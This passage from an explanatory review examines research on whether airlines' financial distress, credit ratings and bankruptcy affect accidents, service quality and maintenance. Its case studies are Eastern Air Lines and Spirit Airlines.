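
If Noronha and Singal had counted only accidents, and not incidents as well, they might have found no effect. Assuming airlines' ratings have a standard deviation of one letter, the rough formula used earlier for margins gives about 700 events as the number a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% effect. Large US airlines had 24 accidents in 1990, and at that rate they would take almost 30 years to reach 700.

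Incident counts have the same reporting biases as Rose's data, so the true difference between ratings could be larger or smaller than 10%. Incidents may also cluster, in which case a Poisson model like Noronha and Singal's would make the result look more certain than it is. Pérez-Granja and colleagues make a similar criticism of the accident research as a whole, arguing that accident counts vary more and include more zeros than a Poisson model allows. However, Rose tested the Poisson assumption, as did Dionne and colleagues, and neither study rejected it.

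### Airlines without ratings

Groff considers bond ratings of limited use for safety oversight because only the largest airlines issue bonds. Ratings therefore leave out many of the airlines for which Rose found the strongest link between profits and accidents. For the same reason, Noronha and Singal's 10% figure may not apply to small airlines, where the effect of financial weakness could be larger.

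Many airlines still lack credit ratings. Credit Benchmark's *Prolonged Credit Turbulence for Global Airlines* (2021) notes that traditional agencies do not rate most of the airlines in its worldwide figures. Many individual bonds are rated, but governments guarantee some bonds issued by national airlines. A guaranteed bond can have a good rating because the government is sound, even if the airline is failing. The guarantee protects only bondholders, so the airline's suppliers still risk not getting paid. A study that used such ratings could mistake a distressed airline for a healthy one. This problem matters more for research on national airlines abroad than for a study of US airlines.

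Many rated airlines are near the bottom of the scale, which Groff attributes to the industry's thin margins and high capital costs. By Credit Benchmark's own grades, 80% of airlines were below investment grade in July 2021, and more than half of those were in a single category, bb. The pandemic had made matters worse than usual, but the bunching is a problem in ordinary years too, because it leaves fewer differences in ratings for a study to compare. A low rating also has little room to fall, so an airline's finances may get much worse while its rating hardly changes.

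### What a low rating may reflect

Noronha and Singal looked at mishaps that came after the rating, so those mishaps could not have caused it. But an earlier accident could have lowered the rating, and the same lasting unsafe practices that led to that accident could have led to the later mishaps. A lower rating can also make an airline's finances worse. IATA's *Credit ratings improve but are still below 2019 levels* describes how airlines took on more debt during the pandemic, received lower ratings and then had to pay more to borrow. If the same thing happens after a crash, the resulting shortage of money could make another accident more likely.

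Groff doubts that ratings give any advance warning, arguing that an airline has usually felt the effects of its financial trouble by the time its credit rating falls. This argument is partly about the ratings available to FAA inspectors, which a credit bureau calculated with a statistical model. Analysts at a bond rating agency, by contrast, can take account of a rival's plans or a loan that falls due next year. But Noronha and Singal themselves acknowledged that bond ratings change slowly. Such ratings can still predict mishaps, because an airline that was weak last year is often still weak this year, but they are less useful for telling when an airline has started to become more dangerous.

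Good bond ratings, like good profits, may partly reflect good management. Fardnia (2020), in *Essays in Corporate Governance*, found that airline safety depends on an airline's governance as well as its financial health. Noronha and Singal did not control for governance, so part of the 10% they reported could reflect management rather than financial health.

Rose's method of comparing each airline with itself over time works less well for bond ratings because they seldom change. When they do, the change may follow a change of management, which could also affect the airline's accident rate.

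A shock that lowers ratings at good and bad airlines alike would be more informative. The pandemic came close, since Credit Benchmark's measure of airlines' credit risk more than tripled between February 2020 and July 2021, mostly for reasons outside management's control. But airlines also parked aircraft and flew far less during those months, and pilots had less practice, so any change in accident rates would be hard to attribute to finances.

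### How the results compare with those for margins

Noronha and Singal's result is similar in size to Rose's. With her average coefficient of −0.97, an airline would need a margin about 11 percentage points higher to have 10% fewer accidents. That is a big difference, nearly one and a half standard deviations in her data. But a one-letter difference in bond rating may also be big, so the comparison does not show that ratings are the better predictor.

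Ratings predicted mishaps in a sample of large airlines, which is more surprising because Rose found almost no link between margins and accidents among the very largest. Ratings may reflect weaknesses at these airlines, such as heavy debt, that one year's margin does not. The two results also may not conflict, because Rose's estimate for her largest airlines was too imprecise to rule out an average-sized effect, and some of the airlines she classed as medium, such as Continental and Pan American, were large enough to issue bonds.

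Pérez-Granja and colleagues found that profits were still related to accidents in quarterly US data from 1991 to 2018. Their model separates the chance of having any accident from the number of accidents an airline has. More profitable airlines were less likely to have an accident, and their accidents were less severe. But among airlines that had at least one accident, higher profits were associated with a higher expected number. The study therefore only partly supports Rose's finding.

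Wang and colleagues (2013), whose study Pérez-Granja and colleagues review, used another measure of distress, Altman's Z-score, and found no direct link between it and safety for US airlines from 1991 to 2008. The Z-score was designed to predict bankruptcy and combines several figures from a company's accounts. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that accident risk depends mainly on an airline's chance of survival, but it is weak evidence because accidents were as rare in this study as in the others.

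Noronha and Singal did not control for profit margins, and Rose did not test bond ratings. A study that included both measures could compare airlines with equally poor margins but different ratings, which would help separate the accident risk of being close to failure from that of poor management.

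## What happens to safety and service around bankruptcy

A Chapter 11 filing immediately suspends payments on many of an airline's debts, so the airline may be under less financial pressure in bankruptcy than in the months before it. Accidents are too rare to show the effect of this change clearly, so researchers have mostly looked at lost luggage, late flights and the age of aircraft.

### Before, during and after Chapter 11

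Before an airline files for bankruptcy, it has to pay all its bills from shrinking cash, and its owners have little left to lose. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2011), Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios describe a cut in quality at this stage as an "involuntary loan from consumers". Passengers pay for the service they remember, and the airline hopes business will recover before they notice the cut.

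Once an airline files for bankruptcy, it can borrow more easily because the judge can rank new loans ahead of old debts. It can return aircraft it no longer wants and change labour contracts if talks with the unions fail. It gets less relief on the aircraft it keeps, because the suspension of payments does not cover aircraft financing.

Chapter 11 also changes who stands to lose from a crash. Managers propose a reorganisation plan, and each class of creditors votes on it. Creditors often exchange their claims for shares, so they may soon own the airline and would suffer if it ruined its reputation. The managers must also convince the judge that the airline can survive. Phillips and Sertsios therefore expect managers to take a longer view than they did just before the filing.

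An airline that leaves Chapter 11 usually has lower debts, rents and wages, but it has to pay interest again and the court stops supervising it. The table shows Midland, the invented airline, at all three stages. In this example, none of Midland's debt is for aircraft, creditors exchange half of the debt for shares, and Midland cuts its operating costs by about 3%. The example leaves out legal fees and any passengers who book elsewhere.

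| Midland's yearly accounts | Before filing | In Chapter 11 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating revenues | $192 million | $192 million | $192 million |
| Operating expenses | $190 million | $190 million | $184 million |
| Interest paid | $8 million | None | $4 million |
| Cash left over | −$6 million | $2 million | $4 million |

If Midland had halved its debt without cutting its costs, it would still be $2 million short every year after leaving Chapter 11. Where the savings come from also matters for safety, because saving $6 million on mechanics might make flying more dangerous, while saving the same amount on rent does not.

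### Service in distress and in bankruptcy

Phillips and Sertsios tested whether service gets worse before a bankruptcy filing and better after it. They followed 21 US airlines from 1997 to 2008, for a total of 647 airline-quarters. Eight of the airlines went through Chapter 11 during those years, US Airways twice, for a combined 59 quarters.

To measure distress, they estimated each airline's chance of defaulting in the next quarter from its debts and share price movements. They could not do this for airlines in Chapter 11, whose shares had stopped trading, so they made two separate comparisons. The first related service to the chance of default among airlines outside bankruptcy. The second compared the 59 quarters in which an airline was bankrupt with 133 quarters in which an airline's chance of default was above 10%. The chance of default in those 133 quarters averaged 60%.

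| | Healthy airline | 60% chance of default | In Chapter 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled bags per 1,000 passengers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Average delay of a late flight | 52 minutes | 65 minutes | 43 minutes |

By these estimates, an airline in Chapter 11 gives slightly better service than a healthy one. The figures are approximate because the model estimates changes in the inverse of each measure. For luggage, subtracting the published effect of distress from the inverse of 5.8 gives 8.7 mishandled bags rather than 7.7, though both are increases from 5.8.

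Poor service can also cause distress by driving passengers away. To account for this, Phillips and Sertsios used the share of an airline's assets that creditors could recover in a liquidation. Airlines with a larger share can borrow more, which makes them more likely to default. If this share affects service only through the airline's finances, any service differences associated with it must come from those finances.

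That assumption is open to doubt. An airline that has bought new aircraft has more assets to sell, and new aircraft may break down less often. In that case the method would understate the harm done by distress and overstate the improvement in Chapter 11. Phillips and Sertsios reply that a bias in one direction cannot explain both why service gets worse in distress and why it gets better in bankruptcy. That is true, but the bias could still account for part of the improvement in Chapter 11.

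The results for distress also depend heavily on this method. When Phillips and Sertsios simply related service to the chance of default, the effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The estimated fall in fares at an airline with a high chance of default shrank from 28% to a few per cent.

They take the fare cuts as evidence that a shortage of cash does not explain their results, since an airline needs no cash to lower its fares. They think distressed airlines are giving up future profits, which may go to creditors anyway, for income now. But fares and service could fall for different reasons. An airline that is short of cash might cut fares to fill seats this month and cut baggage staff because it cannot pay them.

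In 1995, Severin Borenstein and Nancy Rose offered another explanation for the low fares. They found that fares fell before a bankruptcy filing and stayed level during bankruptcy. They suggested that passengers expect worse service from a distressed airline and will pay less to fly with it. Phillips and Sertsios allowed for changes in demand and still found that fares fell.

### Delays, cancellations and older aircraft

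*Are the Bankrupt Skies the Friendliest?* (Ciliberto and Schenone, 2010) also followed airlines after they left bankruptcy. It studied nonstop flights between airports in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas from 1997 to 2007. The data include six bankruptcies: two at US Airways and one each at United, Delta, Northwest and ATA. The paper compared each airline's service on a route with its earlier service on the same route, leaving out the last two quarters before filing.

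| Measure | Change during Chapter 11 | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Flights at least 15 minutes late | 9% fewer | None |
| Cancelled flights | 8% fewer | 3% more |
| Age of the oldest aircraft model on the route | 9% lower | 9% lower |

The average airline in these data made 292 flights a quarter on a route, and 58 of them arrived late. A 9% drop in late arrivals means about five fewer late flights per route each quarter. Cancellations averaged about eight a quarter, so an 8% drop means about two fewer every three quarters.

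Bankrupt airlines also fly less, and a smaller schedule is easier to keep. Ciliberto and Schenone controlled for the number of flights on each route, but this would not capture another effect of shrinking the whole network, which is that the airline may have spare aircraft and crews to send wherever something goes wrong.

The estimated effect of bankruptcy on delays depends on the method. Delays seem to fall by 9% during bankruptcy after adjusting for changes that affected all airlines in the same quarter, but to rise by about 2% without that adjustment. The adjustment is sensible because weather and demand change from quarter to quarter, but the improvement appears only in comparison with other airlines.

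The published standard errors, which come from more than 139,000 observations, make the results look more precise than they are. When Delta filed, all its routes entered Chapter 11 on the same day, so a thousand Delta routes are evidence about only one bankruptcy. Phillips and Sertsios ran a similar comparison of routes. When they allowed for the fact that an airline's routes tend to be affected together, their estimated improvement in punctuality during bankruptcy was only marginally significant, and the decline during distress was not significant.

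Both studies still find better service during Chapter 11, using different methods. But they cover many of the same bankruptcies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had covered different airlines.

Delays returned to their old level after the airline left Chapter 11, even though its costs were still lower, so lower costs probably didn't cause the improvement. It seems more likely that the improvement came from the pause in debt payments or from managers' need to impress creditors and the judge, both of which end when the case does.

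The change in aircraft did last, probably because bankruptcy lets an airline permanently return old leased aircraft. But "age" here means years since the manufacturer first delivered that model. Airbus first delivered the A320 in 1988, so an A320 built in 2005 would count as 17 years old that year. The average age was about 20 years, so a 9% fall is a little under two years. The result shows that bankrupt airlines dropped older designs. Newer designs may well be safer, but the measure does not show how worn the remaining aircraft were or how well the airline maintained them.

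### Punctuality is not safety

Phillips and Sertsios left accidents out of their study because they are rare, and because Rhoades and Waguespack had found that safety and service quality are highly correlated. That correlation is some reason to think that airlines careless about service are also careless about safety, but it doesn't show that the two move together when an airline runs short of money. Managers might accept more lost luggage to protect maintenance, since a lost suitcase costs far less than a crash.

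Punctuality can conflict with safety. A flight leaves late when a mechanic finds a fault and grounds the aircraft, so if mechanics do fewer checks and find fewer faults, more flights leave on time. Neglected aircraft will probably break down more often eventually and cause delays, but the improvement in punctuality that Ciliberto and Schenone measured lasted only as long as the bankruptcies, mostly one to three years.

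Some of the savings that airlines made in those bankruptcies came from maintenance. *Are the Bankrupt Skies the Friendliest?* (Ciliberto and Schenone, 2012), a later version of the study, collects press reports on what each airline cut. United laid off 646 mechanics within two weeks of filing in December 2002, because it was flying less. In its second bankruptcy, US Airways reached a deal with General Electric to lower its engine maintenance costs. Northwest replaced 4,400 machinists and related employees with cheaper workers and outside contractors. These cuts don't prove that maintenance got worse, since an airline with fewer flights needs fewer mechanics, and contractors can be as careful as employees. But passengers could not have seen a decline in maintenance, and delays and lost luggage would not reliably reveal one.

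### Counting accidents around bankruptcies

Ciliberto and Schenone also collected the NTSB's records of accidents and incidents from 1993 to 2006. Across all the airlines and routes, they found 18 fatal accidents, 275 nonfatal accidents and 275 incidents. They ran regressions on these events but did not print the results. They concluded that there were too few events per airline, route and quarter to learn anything significant.

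The main obstacle is that few accidents happen while an airline is in Chapter 11. Dividing the data into route-quarters matters less, because a Poisson model can handle thousands of them with no accidents. If bankrupt airlines did 9% of the flying, which is their share of the airline-quarters in Phillips and Sertsios's data, they would be expected to have about 26 of the 293 accidents. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, accidents would have to be roughly 60–80% more frequent in bankruptcy than outside it. Counting incidents as well would lower that threshold to about 40–50%, but would bring back the problem of uneven reporting.

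Such a test could rule out a very large increase in risk, but it could not detect an effect as small as Rose's, which was about 10% more accidents when an airline's margin was ten percentage points lower.

Researchers would also have to count accidents per flight, because bankrupt airlines shrink. Borenstein and Rose found in 2003 that these airlines cut the number of flights they operate from an airport. The flights an airline drops may differ from those it keeps. An airline that gives up short routes to small airports and retires its oldest aircraft could have a lower accident rate even if its maintenance got worse.

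Both studies of service also exclude airlines that filed for liquidation under Chapter 7, which may include the most desperate cases. The airlines in Ciliberto and Schenone's six bankruptcies all emerged from Chapter 11, but Eastern Air Lines did not, nor did Spirit Airlines after its second filing.

### Eastern Air Lines

Eastern was one of the six largest airlines in Rose's 1990 study and had been in financial trouble since the early 1980s. Texas Air, a holding company run by Frank Lorenzo, bought Eastern in 1986 and demanded deep pay cuts from its unions. The machinists' union, which represented Eastern's mechanics, went on strike in March 1989. Most pilots refused to cross the picket lines, and Eastern filed for Chapter 11 within days. In April 1990 the bankruptcy judge transferred control of the airline from Texas Air to a trustee. Eastern stopped flying in January 1991.

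In July 1990 a federal grand jury in Brooklyn indicted Eastern and several of its managers on 60 counts. Prosecutors alleged that managers had pressed staff to skip maintenance and sign off on work that nobody had done, so that aircraft could leave on time. Eastern pleaded guilty to some of the charges in 1991, after it had closed.

The case is a direct example of punctuality at the expense of safety. A study of delays would have counted the flights that left on time as good service. The case also shows how a shortage of money could affect maintenance work without anyone formally cutting the maintenance budget, because cancelling a flight loses revenue and an order from managers to keep aircraft moving costs nothing.

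The alleged offences began in 1985, almost four years before Eastern filed for bankruptcy, which fits the idea that the period before a filing is dangerous. But they also continued into 1989, after the filing, so Chapter 11 apparently did not stop them immediately. Judges and creditors look mainly at cash and business plans and do not inspect aircraft, and a false maintenance record can deceive them as easily as anyone else.

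It is hard to say how much of this was due to financial trouble. Eastern's managers and unions were in bitter conflict throughout those years, and a badly run airline might have falsified its records even when it was profitable. The conflict may also have helped expose the practice, because mechanics who distrusted their managers had more reason to report them. An airline with the same habits but better labour relations might have escaped notice. The charges concerned records and maintenance, so they do not show that Eastern had more accidents as a result.

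### Spirit Airlines

Spirit, a Florida airline that sold very cheap tickets and charged extra for almost everything else, first filed for Chapter 11 in November 2024. A federal judge had already blocked its $3.8 billion sale to JetBlue. NPR's Joel Rose (2026), in *Spirit Airlines ceases operations after escalating financial struggles*, adds that larger airlines had started to offer cheap basic fares, which took away much of Spirit's advantage.

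Spirit's first bankruptcy was short. The airline cut about $795 million of debt and left Chapter 11 in March 2025, but filed for bankruptcy again that August, as Yamat (2025) reported in *Spirit Airlines files for bankruptcy again*. A court-appointed examiner concluded that the second filing had not been reasonably foreseeable when Spirit emerged from the first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spirit Examiner Clears Airline of Bad Faith in First Bankruptcy* (2025).

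Lawyers at the firm Cleary were more critical. They argue in Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse* that Spirit avoided many of the tools Chapter 11 offers for changing an airline's operations, and that this may have led to its second bankruptcy and closure. If so, Spirit would resemble the version of Midland that halves its debt but keeps its old costs and still loses money every year.

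Spirit shrank during its second bankruptcy. Its share of US passengers fell from 5.1% in February 2025 to 3.9% a year later. Fortune (2026) reported that by late February 2026 the airline had a preliminary deal with its lenders and expected to leave Chapter 11 by early summer as a smaller carrier. Then the war with Iran drove up the price of jet fuel. Spirit's lawyer told the court that the increase had cost the airline about $100 million in March and April alone (Yamat, 2026, *Spirit Airlines has stopped flying. Here's what happens next*).

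The federal rescue of Spirit Airlines that the press described in April never happened. The government proposed $500 million in financing in exchange for warrants (rights to buy shares) equivalent to 90% of Spirit's equity, according to Fox Business' *Spirit Airlines to cease operations after federal government bailout fails to materialize*. Officials disagreed about whether to fund it. Aviation Week's *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down After Rescue Talks Collapse* attributes the failed talks to a lack of support from key bondholders.

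Spirit stopped flying on 2 May 2026. It announced the closure in the middle of the night, after its last flights had landed safely. Three days later the bankruptcy judge, Sean Lane, approved a plan to sell everything it owned. In September the court cleared the sale of 27 aircraft for about $668 million. *Spirit Cleared to Sell 27 Aircraft for $668 Million* (Vasile, 2026) describes them as Spirit's last major group of aircraft.

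By November Spirit was mainly a set of assets to be divided among creditors. A judge approved the sale of its business records to Google for $10 million, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. Several pilots' unions had objected to including confidential safety information in the sale, according to ch-aviation's *US unions oppose Spirit-Google safety data sale*. Airlines learn about many hazards only when crews report them. Pilots at other airlines may report less if they think their reports might be sold in a bankruptcy, especially if their airline looks likely to fail.

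Evidence on Spirit's safety during these bankruptcies is much thinner than that on its finances. BriefGlance's *Spirit Airlines Maintains FAA Safety Award Streak Amidst Operational Scrutiny* reports that Spirit ranked third for punctuality among the ten largest North American airlines in 2025, when it spent about half the year in Chapter 11. That fits the studies of service, but a single ranking does not show whether Spirit's punctuality had improved. The FAA award in the title requires every eligible mechanic to complete safety training every year. Spirit evidently kept that training going, which is mildly reassuring, but the award does not measure the quality of its maintenance.

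The loss of staff was one possible source of risk. Spirit had high attrition after its 2025 filing because of uncertainty about its future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Spirit Airlines Wind-Down Plan Calls for Millions in Bonus Pay* (2026). A bankrupt airline may lose experienced people even if it wants to keep them, and a Chapter 11 filing makes this worse by making it public that their jobs are in danger. Punctuality and fleet age would not measure this loss directly.

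### Why single cases prove little

People remember Eastern because prosecutors charged it, but nobody keeps a list of airlines that went bankrupt and maintained their aircraft properly. Choosing cases by their outcome would make bankruptcy look dangerous even if it had no effect. There is also no airline with the same managers and unions but plenty of money to compare Eastern with, so its history cannot show whether the managers, the unions or the lack of money caused the false records.

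A clean record proves just as little, because an airline could easily get through bankruptcy without an accident even if its risk of having one had doubled.

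## Safety spending and managers' responses to poor results

Eastern's false maintenance records show what some managers did when money was short, but they come from a single airline. To find out whether a shortage of money generally leads managers to neglect safety, researchers need to measure airlines' safety spending or maintenance work. Most have not done this because, as Stamolampros notes, safety investments are hard to observe and to separate from other costs.

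### Adding safety spending to the model

Rose related finances directly to accidents. A model that includes safety spending separates the effect of finances on spending from the effect of spending on accidents. Suppose Midland, the invented airline, cuts safety spending by 2% for each percentage point of margin it loses, and each 1% cut causes 0.5% more accidents. Losing one point of margin then causes 2 × 0.5, or 1%, more accidents, about what Rose found on average.

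The split also helps explain why a study might find no link between finances and accidents. Managers may protect safety spending when profits fall, or cut it without doing much harm.

Accidents can change spending too. If airlines retrain crews and replace equipment after a crash, high spending will often coincide with a bad accident record, and a simple comparison could make safety spending look useless or even harmful. Researchers can deal with this by estimating both effects together. Let F be the change in an airline's margin in percentage points, S the percentage change in its safety spending and A the percentage change in its accidents. Then

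S = aF + cA

A = −bS

and substituting the first equation into the second gives

A = −abF / (1 + bc)

At Midland, a one-point fall in margin leads managers to cut safety spending by 2% (a = 2), and each 1% cut in spending raises accidents by 0.5% (b = 0.5). If accidents do not affect spending (c = 0), a one-point fall in margin raises accidents by 1%. If managers spend 0.2% more for each 1% rise in accidents (c = 0.2), they restore a little of what they cut, and accidents rise by only 0.91%.

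To separate the effect of safety spending on accidents from the effect of accidents on safety spending, researchers need something that directly affects only one of the two. For example, if harsh winters cause accidents but do not otherwise change training budgets, researchers can learn how managers respond to accidents from what airlines spend on training after a harsh winter.

Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013), in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, estimated a model in which safety spending and an airline's tendency to have accidents could affect each other. They found that safety spending reduced this tendency. The tendency also had a significant effect on spending, presumably because airlines spend more after accidents. But an airline's financial condition did not appear to affect either its safety spending or its accidents. In terms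 of the Midland example, b and c mattered but a was close to zero.

### Does this contradict Rose?

The two studies have no years in common, but that does not seem enough to explain their conflicting results. Rose's data end in 1986, while those of Wang and colleagues cover 1991–2008, according to Pérez-Granja and colleagues. The link could have weakened in between, for instance if it had depended on which airlines could afford the first jets. But Pérez-Granja and colleagues found that profitable US airlines were less likely to have an accident in 1991–2018. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives*, which covers 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016, also found lower accident rates at profitable airlines, though some of that difference may come from the countries, since an airline in a rich country may have both better profits and better airports.

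The choice of financial measure may matter more. Wang and colleagues used Altman's Z-score, which adds up five ratios, only one of which measures operating profit. Another uses retained earnings, the profits a company has kept over its whole life, so a profitable young airline can score lower than an old one that is losing money. The Z-score also includes working capital, and higher working capital was associated with more incidents at some of the airlines Rose studied. If the components of the score have opposite effects on safety, the total may show no effect.

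The result for accidents could also be due to chance. According to Brigham Young University, the NTSB recorded 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007, almost the same period. By the rough formula used earlier, a study of all 915 would have about a 60% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Rose found, if airlines' margins varied as much as in her data.

The spending result is harder to dismiss in this way. Airlines have costs every quarter whether or not they have accidents, so researchers have far more data on spending than on crashes. If distressed airlines generally made deep cuts to safety budgets, a study like this should have had a good chance of finding them.

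However, an airline can take less care even if its safety spending stays the same. Suppose Midland cannot afford new aircraft and must spend an extra $4 million repairing old ones, so it cuts $4 million from optional inspections and training. Its total safety spending has not changed, but its aircraft are older and its staff are less prepared.

Stamolampros used violations of workplace safety rules as another measure of managers' choices, arguing that they reflect a firm's decisions more accurately than accidents, which depend heavily on chance. In 2,595 inspection reports on US airlines, violations per inspection rose three months after increases in fuel prices and interest rates. This suggests that financial pressure changes what managers do, contrary to the result for spending.

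But these violations concern employees' working conditions, and managers could neglect those while still maintaining the aircraft. The estimated effect of violations on accidents is also reliable only if fuel prices affect accidents solely through violations. Stamolampros himself notes that when fuel is expensive, airlines may load smaller reserves, which leaves pilots fewer alternatives if they cannot land as planned.

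### Longer intervals between engine overhauls

Maintenance records show more directly what airlines did. Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, used records from the engine manufacturer Pratt & Whitney to study why airlines went longer between engine overhauls after deregulation. Deregulation still appeared to be a cause after he allowed for other influences, but it did not lead to more engine shutdowns.

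Kennet's explanation is that competition led airlines to time their overhauls better. He adds that airlines may have improved the work itself by paying less attention to minor problems between scheduled visits.

Kennet (1994), in *A Structural Model of Aircraft Engine Maintenance*, tested whether airline maintenance staff repeatedly compared the cost of an overhaul with the expected cost of running the engine longer, including the risk that it would fail. A model based on this comparison fitted the histories of 42 engines after deregulation but not before it.

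An invented example shows how the balance works. Suppose an overhaul costs $1 million. The expected cost of engine failure is $20,000 in the first thousand hours after an overhaul, $40,000 in the second thousand, and so on. If an airline overhauls the engine every T thousand hours, its average cost in dollars per thousand hours is

1,000,000/T + 10,000 × (T + 1)

| Hours between overhauls | Overhaul cost per 1,000 hours | Expected failure cost per 1,000 hours | Total |
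|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $260,000 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 | $210,000 |
| 14,000 | $71,000 | $150,000 | $221,000 |

An airline with protected fares could afford to overhaul its engines every 5,000 hours. Competition would give it a reason to wait until 10,000 hours, the cheapest interval. In this example, the change raises the expected cost of failures by more than 80%. Since Kennet found no increase in shutdowns, the real risk probably rose much less steeply with an engine's hours than it does here, or better overhauls made up for the longer wait. The sample of 42 engines may also have been too small to reveal a modest increase.

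Kennet compared airlines before and after deregulation and did not separate rich airlines from poor ones, but the Midland example suggests how a poor airline might differ. If Midland is so short of cash that it treats a $1 million overhaul as if it cost $2 million, its cheapest interval between overhauls rises to about 14,000 hours. The interval rises just as much if Midland has enough cash but its owners expect to bear only half the cost of a failure. Unusually long intervals at distressed airlines would therefore show that they were taking more risk, but not whether the reason was financing constraints or limited liability.

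### What set off the accidents

In *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, Oster and Zorn (1987) found the 71% fall in accidents that began with equipment failure by reading the NTSB's accident briefs and sorting the accidents by main factor. The table shows their results for scheduled domestic flights by the trunk and local service airlines, excluding Alaska and Hawaii.

| Main factor | Accidents per million departures, 1970–78 | Accidents per million departures, 1979–85 | Change |
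|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 1.49 | 0.43 | −71% |
| Seatbelt not fastened | 1.49 | 0.68 | −54% |
| Weather | 0.82 | 0.33 | −60% |
| Pilot error | 0.54 | 0.21 | −61% |
| Air traffic control | 0.26 | 0.11 | −58% |
| Ground crew error | 0.23 | 0.11 | −52% |
| Private and other non-airline aircraft | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
| Other | 0.39 | 0.50 | +28% |
| All accidents | 5.28 | 2.42 | −54% |

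Oster and Zorn classed an accident as an equipment failure if a mechanical or electrical fault started it, even if other factors contributed. They did not separate faults that mechanics could have prevented, such as a crack they should have noticed, from faults nobody could have foreseen, such as the failure of a tyre with no visible wear. They assumed that unpreventable faults would occur randomly over time, so any trend would come from changes in maintenance or from better aircraft design.

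Better design may account for much of the 71% and could have hidden a small decline in maintenance. Accidents caused by weather fell by 60%, though the weather presumably did not improve, which suggests that flying was becoming safer for reasons unrelated to any one airline's care.

The later rate for equipment failures is also based on few accidents, only about 12 in 1979–85, as implied by the published rates. The NTSB had not yet published a cause for nine accidents in 1984 and 1985, so Oster and Zorn put them under "other", which helps explain why that category grew. Even if all nine had begun with equipment failures, the rate would have fallen by about half, which is still evidence against widespread neglect at the established airlines.

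*The Impact of Deregulation on the Employment and Wages of Airline Mechanics* estimates that deregulation shifted 5,000 to 7,000 maintenance jobs from the trunk airlines to smaller ones. Smaller airlines had taken over some of the trunk airlines' routes, so a trunk airline with fewer mechanics was not necessarily neglecting its aircraft.

Commuter airlines show a clearer difference by size. In 1979–85, accidents that began with equipment failure killed 0.11 passengers per million boardings at the 20 largest commuter airlines, 0.52 at the next 30 and 1.15 at the rest. Lack of money might be part of the reason, but Oster and Zorn suggest others. A larger airline can employ specialised mechanics and stock more spare parts. The smallest airlines flew more piston-engined aircraft, which are harder to maintain, and many of the FAA's stricter 1978 rules did not cover aircraft with nine or fewer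 passenger seats. A small airline could have all these disadvantages even in a profitable year.

### Profit targets

These studies, like most on accidents, assume that a shortage of money gets steadily worse as profits fall. In a 2013 study, Peter Madsen, a management researcher at BYU, instead looked at how an airline's profits compared with its target. He drew on the behavioural theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March developed in the 1960s. In this theory, managers aim for a result they consider good enough rather than the highest possible profit, and pay most attention to whether they are reaching it.

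Researchers usually cannot observe the target, so they estimate it from the firm's own past results, from its rivals' results or from both. A common formula for the part based on a firm's own past is

new target = w × old target + (1 − w) × latest result

where w, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly managers adjust. Suppose Midland has had a margin of 5% for years, so its target is also 5%, and w is one half. If its margin drops to 1%, it misses its target by four points. If the margin stays at 1%, the target falls to 3% the next year, then to 2% and then to 1.5%. Three years after the drop, Midland is only half a point short of its target although it is earning no more than before.

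An airline far below its target has therefore usually seen its profits fall recently, while one that has performed poorly for years may be close to its target. BYU's account of Madsen's study also compares results with the recent past, describing them as much better or much worse.

Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The risk of an accident was highest when an airline's results were close to its target, and it fell by 7% for every 10% by which they differed from the target in either direction. He then repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents reported by the FAA and found the same pattern. If each further 10% has the same proportional effect, the curve looks like a tent with its peak at the target:

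| Financial result | Accident risk (on target = 100) |
|---|---|
| 30% below target | 80 |
| 20% below target | 86 |
| 10% below target | 93 |
| On target | 100 |
| 10% above target | 93 |
| 20% above target | 86 |
| 30% above target | 80 |

Madsen called the effects very small in The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk*. He cited an estimate that someone who flew every day would survive for about 35,000 years on average. With a 7% higher risk, that would still be more than 32,000 years.

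Rose's straight line and Madsen's curve both predict fewer accidents as profits rise above the target. Rose's line predicts more accidents as profits fall further below the target, but Madsen's curve predicts fewer.

Madsen thinks the curve could explain why earlier studies contradicted one another. A straight line fitted to a tent-shaped pattern slopes down if most airlines in the data are above their targets and up if most are below. If they are evenly divided, the line is flat and the study finds no relationship.

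This argument works less well for Rose's study. A target based on recent results stays close to an airline's own average, so most airlines should be above it about as often as below it. If Madsen's curve applied to her data, comparing each airline with its own average should have shown little connection between profits and accidents, but that comparison showed a stronger connection. The curve may describe only the years after deregulation, or something other than targets may explain it.

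### Why risk might peak near the target

Madsen's explanation is that people take more risks when a goal is within reach. Suppose Midland's target is a profit of $10 million and it is heading for $9.5 million. Postponing $1 million of maintenance until the next financial year would take it past the target. If it were heading for $2 million, postponing the work would still leave it far short, and at $20 million it would not need to postpone anything. Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit. He thinks they may become less careful without noticing.

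His accident data show where the risk is highest but not what managers did there. If he is right, airlines slightly below their targets would be more dangerous than those slightly above, since they have more to gain from a small saving. Managers would also postpone more maintenance late in the financial year, when they know roughly what the result will be. Researchers could check both predictions by studying spending, but they would have to look for a dip in spending around the target. They could easily miss it if they used a model in which spending rises or falls steadily with an airline's finances.

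Other causes could produce a similar curve. Small airlines' profits vary more than those of large ones, so small airlines are more often far from their targets. They also have fewer accidents because they fly less. Unless a model fully controls for size, an effect of size may look like an effect of targets. Airlines whose profits have just collapsed may also get rid of their oldest aircraft, as bankrupt airlines did, or FAA inspectors may watch them more closely. Either could make them safer even if their managers were no more careful than before.

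Underreporting of incidents is a less likely explanation. If airlines reported fewer incidents as their profits fell, recorded risk would be lower below the target, but this would not explain why risk was also lower above the target.

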